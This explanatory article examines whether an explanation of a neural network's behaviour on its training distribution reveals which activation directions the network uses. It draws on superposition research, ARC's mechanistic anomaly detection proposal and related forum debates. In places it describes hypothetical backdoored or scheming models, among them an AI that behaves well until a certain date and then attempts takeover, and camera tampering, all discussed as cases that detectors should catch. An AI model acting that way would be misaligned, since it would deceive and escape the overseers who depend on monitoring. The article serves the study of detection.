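# Does explaining a neural network's behaviour on its training distribution reveal which directions it uses?

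## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe its aim as understanding the mechanisms behind networks' capabilities to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals, and they say many problems remain open. Such work often produces an explanation, meaning a simplified account of what the network does. A researcher can check an explanation by measuring how much of the network's behaviour on ordinary data it reproduces. An explanation that reproduces nearly all of that behaviour doesn't necessarily show where inside the network the relevant information sits, and researchers disagree about how often it does.

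### Features as directions

For each input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called its activation. Just as a list of two numbers is a point in a plane, a list of several thousand is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, where the same geometry applies. A direction in that space is a vector u of length one. The component of an activation h along that direction is the dot product u·h, which is found by multiplying the matching entries of u and h and adding the results. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the gender of a word.

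The usual hypothesis is that features correspond to directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature i has its own vector w_i, and features with strengths x_1, x_2, … produce the activation x_1w_1 + x_2w_2 + … They think the evidence for the hypothesis is good, but they offer several working definitions of "feature" without committing to any.

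For example, a layer with only two numbers can represent three features as directions pointing from the centre of a clock face to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the activation is an arrow of length 1 towards 12. A later layer that measures the component along each direction gets 1 for the first feature and −1/2 for each of the others. Setting the negative numbers to zero, a standard operation called ReLU, gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But when the first two features are both present with strength 1, their arrows add up to a single arrow of length 1 towards 2 o'clock, and the later layer ends up with 1/2, 1/2 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. When all three are present with strength 1, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero.

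In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be at right angles. The features therefore interfere with one another, but the interference stays low as long as they rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition without anyone designing it. Their toy network squeezes a list of features x through a narrow layer and is trained to recover it, computing ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a constant offset. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five features, two dimensions and features that were nearly always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important features and dropped the other three. As they made the features sparser, the network began to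 store extra ones, with some interference. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks.

A researcher always scores an explanation on some set of inputs that occur with certain frequencies. This is the reference distribution, D, and it is often the training distribution. Christopher Olah, who co-wrote the toy-models paper, has used a comparison from molecular biology to explain why the choice of D matters. One can keep a table of how strongly each protein binds and work out from it which proteins will outcompete which, or one can keep a list of the proteins that block others in practice. The list shows what matters in the mixtures that normally occur, but it may fail in an unusual one, where the table would still give the right prediction. Olah had a similar problem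 when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found interesting partial explanations, but they failed when he went back to the full training distribution, where the same components were often mainly doing something else. He called the investigation very casual, so it is only an anecdote, but failures like this make people ask how useful an explanation on D is.

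Some features are atypical, meaning that they are absent, constant or very rare on D but may become active on other inputs. Olah guesses that many features of natural language, such as those for particular restaurants or street intersections, are present in fewer than one in 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If occurrences are independent, a sample of a million tokens has at least a 90% chance of missing any given one of these features.

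### What it means to use a direction

A network uses a direction if changing the activation's component along it changes the output and that component varies across natural inputs. The first condition excludes directions along which the activation varies but every later layer ignores the variation. The second excludes dormant directions, where moving the activation would change the output but the activation does not vary on the training distribution D. Whether a direction is in use also depends on which inputs count as natural, since the direction of an atypical feature can be dormant on D but used on a wider set of inputs.

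Even together, the conditions are easy to meet. Suppose one feature moves a two-number activation along (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers, so it responds to changes along (1, 1). Nearly every direction in the plane then meets both conditions to some degree, because it overlaps somewhat with both (1, 0) and (1, 1). Identifying the directions therefore has to mean something stricter, namely finding the direction along which the feature changes the activation (its writing direction) and the direction to which later layers respond (the reading direction).

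The direction a network reads a feature along can differ from the direction it writes it along, because a different reading direction can remove interference from other features. Let feature A, with strength a, write along (1, 0), and let feature B, with strength b, write along (−0.71, 0.71), which is 135 degrees away. Suppose the output should depend on A alone. Reading along A's writing direction gives a − 0.71b, which still depends on B. Reading along (0.71, 0.71), which is perpendicular to B's writing direction, gives 0.71a, and the next weight can scale that back up to a. This reading direction is 45 degrees from A's writing direction, so "the direction for A" in this network is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of the two they mean.

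The problem doesn't arise in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, because the matrix that reads is the transpose of the matrix that writes. They chose this partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction belongs to a feature. Ordinary networks generally have no such constraint. Elhage and colleagues also point out that in some layers, such as a word embedding (the table that assigns a vector to each word), applying an invertible linear map M to the activations and its inverse to the weights that follow gives an identical network. A writing vector w then becomes Mw, and a reading vector r becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀr. This can change the angle between them but not the product r·w, which fixes how strongly the feature affects the reading. In such a layer, the angle therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

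### Two senses of "explaining variance"

Variance is the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean, and to explain it is to predict the quantity's ups and downs. A network offers at least two quantities to predict. One is the output f(x). If the explanation predicts g(x), then the output variance explained is

1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var f(x),

where E is the average over D. The other quantity is a layer's activation h(x). If a reconstruction gives ĥ(x), and h̄ is the mean activation, then the activation variance explained is

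1 − E‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² / E‖h(x) − h̄‖².

An account can score high on one measure and zero on the other. Suppose that on D the two numbers of an activation vary independently, the first with variance 9 and the second with variance 1, and that the output is the second number. An account that keeps the first number and fixes the second at its mean explains 90 per cent of the activation variance and none of the output variance. An account that keeps the second and fixes the first at its mean explains 10 per cent of the activation variance and all of the output variance.

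For outputs, the question is whether an account that predicts what the network does on D also identifies which directions inside it carried the information. It need not, because a rule stated purely in terms of the input could predict every output without mentioning directions. For activations, the explanation may itself be given in terms of directions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a sum of a few of them. The question is then whether later layers respond to those directions or the dictionary only describes where the activations lie. A good score in one sense is not evidence about the other without an argument linking the two.

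### The comment thread

The question arose in a discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a paper that the AI company Anthropic published on January 5, 2023. For this paper, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the earlier toy networks on limited data. According to Anthropic's summary, overfitting in these networks corresponds to storing data points, rather than features, in superposition. A user called LawrenceC outlined the results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Olah, who is also an author of this second paper, replied with a comment on why the results might matter.

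One of Olah's reasons was mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output when something other than the network's normal mechanism produced it. In a follow-up experiment with repeated data, Adam Jermyn had found networks that contained both normal mechanisms and hard-coded special cases. Olah thought it would be very hard to tell these apart without understanding the superposition. He concluded that if superposition is widespread, anomaly detection will require solving it, and so probably isn't much easier than mechanistic interpretability as a whole. He called all of this very uncertain.

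Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed, though he described himself as fairly confused. Many of the routes he found most promising did not require solving superposition, at least in the sense he took Olah to mean. They required decoding it, but perhaps no more than ordinary training does. Training already finds weights that use whatever the earlier layers represent, so one might hope to learn a hypothesis about those weights the same way, without listing the features. He added that this exact argument doesn't quite work.

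Olah replied that any successful method would have to do something equivalent to solving superposition, even if only implicitly. He gave the example of a network with one backdoor feature in superposition with many benign ones, where the task is to tell whether the backdoor fired or the benign features merely combined in an unusual way. He thought that anyone who can tell whether a feature has fired can recover the sparse code, meaning the feature directions and their strengths on each input.

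Greenblatt made the claims at issue in answer to this. He pictured a method that searches for an explanation of the variance on D that doesn't also explain how far the output on a new input departs from the mean. If the search succeeds, the new input is anomalous. He put "explanation" in scare quotes because he meant any object with some of the properties we expect of explanations, and he was not sure which properties it would need. He wrote that a working method must reveal whether atypical features have fired, but need not reveal which ones or along what directions. He expected that the explanation of the variance on D would sometimes show which directions the model uses for important information, but thought this was probably false in general. At a minimum, he found it very unclear how to extract the directions from an approach based on causal scrubbing, a test that resamples everything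 that is irrelevant under a hypothesis and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

The last two claims are distinct, because an explanation could determine which directions a network uses without anyone knowing how to extract them from it. Greenblatt expected that researchers would have to work out which properties of the activations suffice to explain behaviour, and that the solution might stay somewhat implicit. His doubt about causal scrubbing deserves some weight because he helped to develop it. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, which he wrote with Chan, Garriga-Alonso and others, presents the method as an algorithm for evaluating hypotheses about the information at every part of a model, so it needs a hypothesis to start from.

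Greenblatt didn't specify which variance he meant, but variance in the model's output fits better than variance in its activations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets out the problem in general form in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, starting from a real-valued function, so the thing to explain is a single number per input. Greenblatt also talks about explaining how the model behaves, which suggests he meant the output. This is an inference from his wording. If it is right, he gave no view on the related question about activations.

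Greenblatt did not give reasons for his guess. He said he was having trouble articulating his intuitions and promised to walk through an example in a later comment, but the thread contains no such example. When the post was about three years old, the Alignment Forum's *Double Descent* page still listed it with eleven comments, the number in the thread up to and including his promise. He may have worked the example out elsewhere. Olah, who had already made his case about equivalence, did not answer the final comment, and none of his co-authors appears to have done so either. We therefore have a guess from someone who knew the methods well, but not his argument for it. Any argument that would support the guess is either someone else's or a reconstruction, and Greenblatt might not accept it as his own.

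## Can an unfamiliar feature be detected without knowing its direction?

Greenblatt's comment assumes that noticing an unfamiliar feature is easier than finding it, and mechanistic anomaly detection only requires noticing it. This approach comes from ARC, a research organisation that looks for theoretical solutions to AI alignment. Paul Christiano described it, as joint work with Mark Xu, in a November 2022 post that he called informal and unpolished.

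### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's example, a diamond sits in a vault full of cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will really stay there or will only appear to because someone has tampered with the cameras or swapped in a fake. The model predicts the same picture in both cases, so comparing outputs won't distinguish them. Looking for strange inputs isn't enough either, because an input can be unusual without the model processing it unusually, and vice versa.

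The proposal starts from a training set D on which the diamond is safe whenever it appears safe. In the model's predictions on D, millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras agree, and the picture stays constant over time. An explanation, in ARC's sense, derives this specific pattern from the model's weights and the properties of D. Saying that training rewarded accurate predictions doesn't count, because that leaves out how the weights produce them. For a model that simulates physics, the derivation might be that cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms, and the arrangement hardly changes from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the fake matches, so the original derivation no longer applies.

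ARC doesn't expect to prove such things about a complex model. It hopes to use heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason for a correlation. Further reasons can overturn these arguments. In 2022 ARC had no adequate formal definition of an explanation, and it thought causal scrubbing might provide an alternative one. The explanation wouldn't need to be human-readable. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* starts from the hope that an explanation has no more parameters than the model, which would allow 175 billion for GPT-3, but it later says this hope isn't quite plausible in general.

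### From an explanation to an alarm

Let f(x) be how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on input x. On a new input x*, the output differs from its average on D by f(x*) − E[f]. ARC asks how much of this difference comes from the reasons that explain the variance of f on D.

The complete explanation can't settle this. Tampering may have a small probability under the training distribution even if no training example contains it, and then the best explanation would list tampering among the ways a diamond can appear on camera. So ARC proposes to work with parts of the explanation:

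1. Find an explanation π of the behaviour on D.
2. Choose a small number ε, larger than the share of the behaviour that bad reasons could account for on D.
3. Consider every part of π that still explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D.
4. Among these parts, find the one that explains least of the new output. If it leaves the output unexplained, raise the alarm.

Suppose that under D the diamond appears safe for three reasons: nobody tries to steal it (70% of cases), a guard stops a thief (29.95%), or someone tampers with the cameras (0.05%). Let ε be 0.1%, so that a part of the explanation is enough if it covers at least 99.9% of cases. A part that omits tampering still covers 99.95%, but one that omits the guard covers only 70.05%. The test therefore flags a new case of tampering but not a new case of a guard stopping a thief. Whoever runs the test needs to know that the bad reasons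 together account for less than ε of cases, but not which reasons are bad.

This depends on what counts as a part. ARC wants the choice of a part to be like choosing terms from a sum. If a part could include or exclude individual inputs arbitrarily, it could cover nearly all of D regardless of how it handled the new input, and the test would be useless. The method can also flag ordinary inputs. If a billion equally important mechanisms drive the behaviour and ε is one in a billion, any one of them is small enough to drop, and the test can't distinguish it from tampering. ARC considers such errors manageable, either by making ε smaller or by asking the AI for plans whose reasons are distributed as they were on D.

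In a comment on ARC's post, Charlie Steiner worried that the scheme needs a second AI to judge the first, and perhaps a third to judge the second. Christiano replied that finding an explanation, and then finding a part of it that fails on the new input, are search problems whose solutions a computer can verify. A computer can do this only once someone has defined "explanation" precisely enough.

### A decision that never changes on D

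Another commenter, Vikrant Varma, proposed a counterexample in which a model already reasons about deception during training, perhaps because it has read ARC's post. That reasoning helps cause the model's training outputs, so it belongs in the explanation π, and later deception would seem to count as normal.

Christiano wasn't sure he fully understood the example, but he thought the proposal could handle it. If the model computes a decision about whether to deceive, and on D that decision is always no, then replacing the decision with its average gives the same behaviour. A part of π that makes this replacement still explains the variance. It doesn't explain a new output that depends on the opposite decision, so the method flags that output as potentially abnormal.

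Let b be +1 if the model internally estimates that the diamond will stay and −1 if it estimates that the diamond will go. Let s be +1 if the model reports its estimate and −1 if it reports the opposite, so that the output is f = s × b. On D, s is always +1, so fixing s at its average gives the prediction g = b, which explains all of the output variance. On a new input with b = −1 and s = −1, the model outputs +1, whereas g is −1. This mismatch flags the input, even though s never varied on D and nobody needed to know that s was related to deception. If s were −1 on a tiny share of D, fixing it would leave so little variance unexplained that the result would be the same.

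Xu gave a similar answer in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2023). Filan described an AI that checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and then tries to take over. Training stops at day 40. Xu replied that any argument for why this system behaves well in training must include the claim that the check always gives the same result. That claim is false on day 50, so one can flag the system without knowing what it is about to do. He conceded that the same rule would flag a harmless system the first time it saw the date 2024.

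### What the alarm leaves out

In these examples, a detector can hold s fixed without locating it, by keeping whatever varies on D and setting everything else to its average. In the simplest case, an activation has four numbers and the last two are always zero on D, so the familiar activations lie in a known plane.

A new input produces the activation (2, 1, 4, 4). Subtracting the part in the familiar plane leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 4, 4). For every input in D, the remainder would be zero. Whether this is a mechanistic anomaly depends on the later layers. If the output is the activation's first number alone, the remainder has no effect and the input is not a mechanistic anomaly. If the output is the first number plus half the third, it is 4 with the remainder and 2 without it, so half of the output comes from outside the familiar plane.

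The remainder may not point along any feature's direction. Suppose feature A writes along (0, 0, 1, 0) with strength 7, and feature B writes along (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Their sum is (0, 0, 4, 4), the remainder above, which lies 45 degrees from A's direction and about 82 degrees from B's. One feature writing along (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) could have produced the same remainder, and so could two features writing along the third and fourth axes with strength 4 each. The alarm is correct in all three cases, but it doesn't show which one occurred.

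Even when an unfamiliar feature fires alone, the remainder can point in the wrong direction. If the feature writes along (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), most of its effect falls inside the familiar plane and looks like a change in a familiar feature. The remainder points along the third axis, 53 degrees from the true direction. Collecting many alarms might help, because features that fire in different combinations leave different remainders. But this requires many inputs on which the unfamiliar features are active, and a detector has to work on the first such input.

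Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors built on models' internal features. They trained the detectors to flag inputs from a test environment that differed substantially from the training environment, and tried many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors discriminated very well on some tasks, but not all. Detection from internal features can therefore sometimes work in practice, but this result doesn't establish whether a detector could recover the responsible directions.

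### When the unfamiliar direction lies inside the familiar space

With superposition, an atypical feature may leave no remainder once the familiar features are accounted for. For example, a layer might have two dimensions, with familiar features A and B writing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) at strengths between 0 and 1 and never firing together on D. An atypical feature C writes along (0.71, 0.71). A and B already span the plane, so C leaves no remainder.

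Detection may still be possible. Suppose a later neuron adds the two numbers, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. On D the neuron stays at zero, because A or B alone can't push the sum above 1. When C fires with strength 1, the neuron rises to about 0.4. Christiano's method would fix the neuron at zero, its average on D, and flag an output that depends on the new value of 0.4. Again the alarm doesn't establish C's writing direction, because a feature writing along (0.6, 0.8) would also raise the neuron to 0.4.

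However, A and B firing together, each with strength 0.71, would produce exactly the same activation as C. Every later layer would then behave identically, so nothing computed from this layer onwards could distinguish the two cases, which is Olah's backdoor problem on a small scale. Activations in an earlier layer might distinguish them if the features are still separate there.

A and B firing together is also new relative to D, so flagging it is reasonable when there are only two features. But a layer that represents 1,000 features, ten of them active at a time, has more than 10²³ possible sets of active features, and almost every input will activate a set that never occurred in training. A detector that flagged them all would be useless. It has to distinguish harmless new combinations from the rest, which requires something close to identifying the familiar features individually. In the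 four-number example, knowing the plane was enough, and any pair of axes would have described it equally well. So Olah's claim that a working detector must implicitly solve superposition is much more persuasive when features are crowded than when unfamiliar features have dimensions to themselves.

ARC's view of explanation comes close to his here. An adequate explanation has to distinguish a model that predicts a human face because a person is in front of the camera from one that predicts a face because someone will tamper with the camera. If a single neuron stood for the person, ARC says, finding that neuron would be the hard part of the explanation. If a direction carries the information instead, explaining the behaviour requires finding that direction. This is the direction for the familiar feature, the person, and the argument doesn't require finding the one for tampering. It is therefore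 compatible with Greenblatt's statement that a detector needn't reveal the directions of atypical features. But the method is less of a shortcut than it first appears, because it still requires finding the directions of familiar features.

Some mechanisms may also be impossible to tell apart by any efficient method. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test picks a random number a smaller than n, computes the remainder of aⁿ divided by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass because of a set of arithmetical coincidences. One example is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. Stronger tests can separate Carmichael numbers from primes, but there is no obvious way to derive them automatically from the Fermat test, and people knew the Fermat test long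 before they found the stronger ones. The post's author knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance that a general principle guaranteeing such tests is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the principle fails, some mechanisms have no efficient test to distinguish them, and interpretability can't supply one.

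### Exploitable mechanisms and harmless novelty

A detector of unusual mechanisms can miss harm that occurs through the usual mechanism, a problem Ramana Kumar raised in the comments on ARC's post. The circuits that the explanation π describes as "object permanence" might really implement an alien concept that matches object permanence on D but fails elsewhere. On a new input, the diamond could be gone even though π still explains the prediction. Varma suggested that a robber might deliberately exploit such a concept.

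Christiano replied that it does no harm if some explanation covers both the training data and the bad case, provided another covers the training data alone, because the method looks for one that doesn't cover the bad case. He asked for a concrete story of what physically makes the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuit treats that event and an undisturbed diamond alike. He couldn't construct one and thought it plausible that none exists, but he accepted that nobody could settle this without a definition of heuristic argument. Kumar also suspected that the approach was unfalsifiable, since a model that "knows" the diamond is gone seems by definition to have a different reason for its prediction. Christiano answered that once the method exists, people can test it on backdoors and on real cases of sensor tampering. That is a fair answer about the finished method, but there is little to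 test until it exists.

The opposite error is to flag things that are new and good. The commenter Vaniver thought important cases would typically be like this, because if nothing has cured a particular cancer before, a new drug can't cure it for the normal reason. Christiano replied that the patient may *be* healthy for any reason, as long as they *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason.

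ARC's sketch of how to distinguish sensor tampering from a new way of saving the diamond uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In Xu's version, each sensor reports a diamond half the time on D. If they were independent, both would do so a quarter of the time, but both do so half the time because a real diamond triggers both. Any explanation of 99.9% of the variance has to include this common cause, but it can leave out the rare coincidence of both sensors misfiring at once. On a new input, the method is to look for a part of the explanation that accounts for each sensor's report separately but not for their agreement. Such a part exists if someone has tampered with both sensors. If the AI has saved the diamond with a new trick, a part that accounts for either sensor's report must include the diamond, which also accounts for the agreement. In 2022, ARC thought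 this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, and set it aside until it had a better definition.

### ARC's position in 2025 and 2026

David Matolcsi, who worked on this agenda at ARC until January 2025, gave a pessimistic account of it in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). He began with a case that ARC had made easier by defining exactly what counts as an anomaly. A slow, trusted model T defines the right answer, and the detector must detect when a fast, untrusted model U's answer differs from T's, without running T. Even so, he saw no way to use T. If U is a strong chess program and T searches every possible continuation, the two will often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching U's activations to steps of T's search.

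He expected many false alarms in the general problem. For example, a robber might attack with nanobots and the AI might defend the diamond with its own. He found it hard to believe that any natural boundary would count this defence as the usual reason and tampering as an unusual one. He suspected that even a new type of drill might set off the alarm, while others at ARC thought it would take something stranger.

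By then ARC had another idea for distinguishing tampering from harmless novelty, which was to look for the inconsistencies that half-finished tampering leaves. If deleting half of the AI's actions makes one camera show a diamond and another show an empty vault, the AI was probably tampering. Matolcsi thought the idea clever but only loosely connected to heuristic explanations. Checking every subset of actions takes exponential time. An AI could also hire people to do the tampering, in which case deleting some of its actions might stop the whole scheme and leave no inconsistency. And if a robber attacks the cameras while an honest AI defends them, deleting half of the defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the method flags the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this last weakness and had no solution.

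Matolcsi's doubt about deceptive models conflicts with Christiano's reply to Varma. A schemer that turns on its operators is arguably acting for its usual reason, because in training too it did whatever would help it gain power in the long run. Christiano's explanation includes s, from the earlier formula, as a separate term, and s changes when the schemer turns. Matolcsi's coarser description, that the output always serves the model's goal, remains true. Both descriptions fit D equally well, so explaining the variance doesn't by itself favour the finer one. Christiano had told Kumar that a heuristic argument must trace which activations are correlated and why, and that simply asserting that the model works isn't enough. Such a rule might require an explanation to include s explicitly, but it would have to come from ARC's definition of explanation, which was unfinished. Matolcsi was more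 worried by the absence of any idea of what the algorithms would look like than by any particular obstacle.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the ARC researcher Mike Winer, who says he speaks only for himself, lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient of ARC's plan. He writes that nobody has managed to formulate it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't begin to say how it would work, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The work is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models achieve low loss. ARC's main technical effort is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as efficiently as by running it on samples. It has opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

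Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes a plan to explain a model's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict how the model will generalise, and use the predictions to build a better training objective. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. He still believes that explanations will help to define objectives by the causes of a regularity, the intuition behind the diamond example, but says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently. He expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all, and thinks there is a less than 50% chance that this is tractable for neural networks.

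## Why can an explanation of training behaviour leave directions out?

Even if someone finds an explanation that accounts for 99.9% of the variance of a network's output on D, it can still omit directions that the network uses. The argument for this is a reconstruction of the reasoning that might have led to Greenblatt's guess, and most of it is textbook statistics applied to activations.

### Features too rare to affect the score

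Suppose a feature is active with probability p and shifts the output by an amount a only when active. Its contribution to the output has mean pa and mean square pa², so its variance is pa² − (pa)² = p(1 − p)a². If the feature is independent of everything else that affects the output, this variance adds to the variance from everything else.

With p = 0.000001 and a = 10, the feature adds about 0.0001 to the variance. If the total variance is 1, an explanation that captures everything except this feature scores 99.99%. Yet on the one input in a million where the feature fires, the output moves by ten standard deviations and the explanation misses the whole shift. In general, an explanation allowed to miss a share ε of the variance can omit any one rare feature that shifts the output by less than about √(ε/p) standard deviations. For ε = 0.001 and this p, the limit is about 32 standard deviations.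 With the same ε, it is 100 for one of Olah's features that occur once in 10 million tokens. If the feature correlates with things the explanation does mention, omitting it lowers the score even less, because they predict part of its effect.

An explanation with a high score can omit only a few rare features at a time. A thousand features like this one would account for 10% of the variance, so a 99.9% explanation could omit at most ten of them. Those could be any ten, so someone who cares about one particular feature, such as a backdoor, can't tell from the score whether the explanation includes it.

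A network can learn a rare feature even when omitting it from an explanation barely affects the score. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the expected reduction in loss from representing a feature is also proportional to p, so a rare feature helps training as little as it helps an explanation. But the expected interference from storing the feature falls faster as p shrinks, because two independent features that each have probability p fire together with probability only p². The same paper suggests that interference between features that fire together is mainly what decides whether a model uses superposition. Training also doesn't stop reducing the loss at 99.9%, so it can still favour storing a feature that contributes very little.

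Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations mostly omit rare features, though it concerns activations rather than outputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When some features fired far more often than others, two common types of sparse autoencoder explained up to 71% of the activation variance but closely matched only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rarity can't fully account for the omissions, however, because when every feature fired equally often, the same two types explained about 67% of the variance and matched only three directions.

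### Features that always occur together

The direction of a common feature can also be hard to identify. Suppose two features always occur together on D with the same strength f, and write along d₁ and d₂. Together they add f(d₁ + d₂) to the activation, so activations on D show only the sum of the two directions. If d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), every activation on D has the form (f, f). The directions (0.3, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1) would produce the same activations because they have the same sum.

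The reading direction is just as uncertain. A later layer could read the first number, the second number or their average, and its output on D would be f in each case. For example, if D consists of photographs in which every ambulance has its lights flashing, d₁ could represent the vehicle and d₂ the lights. An explanation in which the network averages the two would fit D perfectly even if the network responds only to the lights. For an ambulance with its lights off, the three readings would give 1, 0 and 0.5. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends tests of this kind, which shift the inputs in a controlled way that preserves the supposed mechanism and breaks competing shortcuts.

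Real features seldom coincide perfectly. But if the vehicle and the lights differ on one input in a million, choosing the wrong reading causes an error on one input in a million, and the arithmetic for rare features applies again. The wrong reading causes many errors only if the inputs that separate the features are common. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a reason to expect many features that nearly coincide: in real data, including text, a small number of components often approximates the covariance of the features well. The remaining directions still vary, but only slightly.

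The dispute over co-occurring features is partly about how to describe a dataset. In the LessWrong thread on *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, one commenter considered the toy networks of Henighan and colleagues when they have fewer training examples than features. Such a dataset can be described as mixtures of many sparse features, or as one feature per training example. The commenter pointed out that the second description fits equally well and needs fewer features, so preferring the first takes a judgement about which hypotheses are better. Someone replied that, in this experiment, only the networks that learned the original features did better than chance on test data. That is a good reason to prefer the first description, but it comes from the test data. They also acknowledged that other processes might look similar on a small dataset and generalise differently.

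### When the output is linear

Both cases follow from a more general condition, which is easiest to state for a linear readout. Let the output be w·h, where h is the activation and w is a fixed vector of weights. If an explanation replaces w with w + v, and possibly adds a constant to match the average output, its errors on D have variance vᵀSv. Here S is the covariance matrix of h over D, which records how each pair of activation numbers varies together. The variance is zero exactly when v·h has the same value on every input in D. Behaviour on D therefore fixes w exactly when S is invertible. Otherwise, h doesn't vary along some direction, and adding any multiple of that direction to w leaves the fit unchanged.

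For example, suppose every activation on D has the form (x, y, x + y), where x and y vary independently. The weights (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, −1) both give the output x, since 2x + y − (x + y) = x, but the two vectors are about 35 degrees apart. If a new input raises only the third number by 1, the first readout doesn't change and the second falls by 1. In the ambulance example, the activations don't vary along (1, −1), because the two numbers are always equal.

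*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) finds the same freedom in whole layers. If a layer's activations have no component along a direction on the training data, the weight from that direction to each neuron in the next layer can change without altering any output on that data. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, each such direction leaves 1,000 parameters free to change.

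They also argue that those free weights need not matter on other inputs, because training often includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. Nothing in the data counteracts this for a weight that reads an idle direction, so the weight drifts towards zero. The network will then ignore that direction on new inputs as well, and an explanation would be right to omit it.

This is a serious counterargument to the idle-direction case, but it has limits. Weight decay takes time. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a common form of weight decay shrinks a weight by 0.003% per step, which leaves 74% of it after 10,000 steps and 5% after 100,000. The reference distribution D may also be narrower than the training data, so a direction that is idle on D may still have had plenty of training. For a rare feature, the outcome depends on the strength of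 the decay. Suppose the ideal response to the feature is 10, and training minimises p(10 − w)² + λw², where p is the feature's frequency, w is the weight that sets the response, and λ is the decay strength. The best weight is 10p/(p + λ). If p is one in a million, the network learns a response of about 9.1 when λ is 0.0000001, but only 0.9 when λ is 0.00001.

### When a direction varies only slightly

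Directions are rarely exactly idle in practice, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that they never are in real networks. If the activation varies at least a little along every direction, a perfect fit to noiseless outputs would still determine w, but explanations don't have to be perfect. Along a direction in which the activation has variance s, an error of size δ in w adds δ²s to the unexplained variance. If the total variance is 1 and an explanation may miss 0.1% of it, the error in w along that direction can be as large as √(0.001/s). For s = 0.0001 this is about 3.2, and more data from D doesn't reduce it.

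Noise makes w harder to estimate from examples, especially along directions in which the inputs vary little. Suppose the rest of the network adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the output, and we fit a linear regression to 10,000 inputs. Along a principal direction (one whose component doesn't correlate with the others) with variance s, the standard error of the estimate is 0.1/√(10,000s). That is 0.001 when s = 1, 0.1 when s = 0.0001, and 1 when s = 0.000001. If the true weight is 0.5 along a direction with s = 0.000001, the estimate has a 31% chance of having the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error there to 0.1 would take a million inputs.

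S also depends on both the network and D, so activations that hardly vary along a direction on one set of inputs may vary a lot along it on another. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied this for dictionaries like those that sparse autoencoders learn. They compared the strongest activation directions on the original data with the strongest on new data, such as text in another language. They prove that the distance between the two sets is at most proportional to the change in the activations' second moments, which are like covariances but without subtracting the mean. This limit is loose when the weakest direction inside the set is about as strong as the strongest one outside it. Their correction rotates the old dictionary towards the new directions, and it matched or beat full retraining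 on causal tests. The method needs activations from the new inputs, because the rotation can't be worked out from the original ones alone.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines how a network's behaviour changes when seemingly unimportant parts of its activations are discarded. The experimenters trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal representations, for instance by reducing the number of dimensions. The simplified versions consistently matched the originals more closely on data like the training set than on tests of systematic generalisation. Sometimes the simplified version failed where the original generalised, and sometimes it generalised better, which is also a failure because an explanation of a network should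 reproduce its mistakes.

### Would a perfect score be enough?

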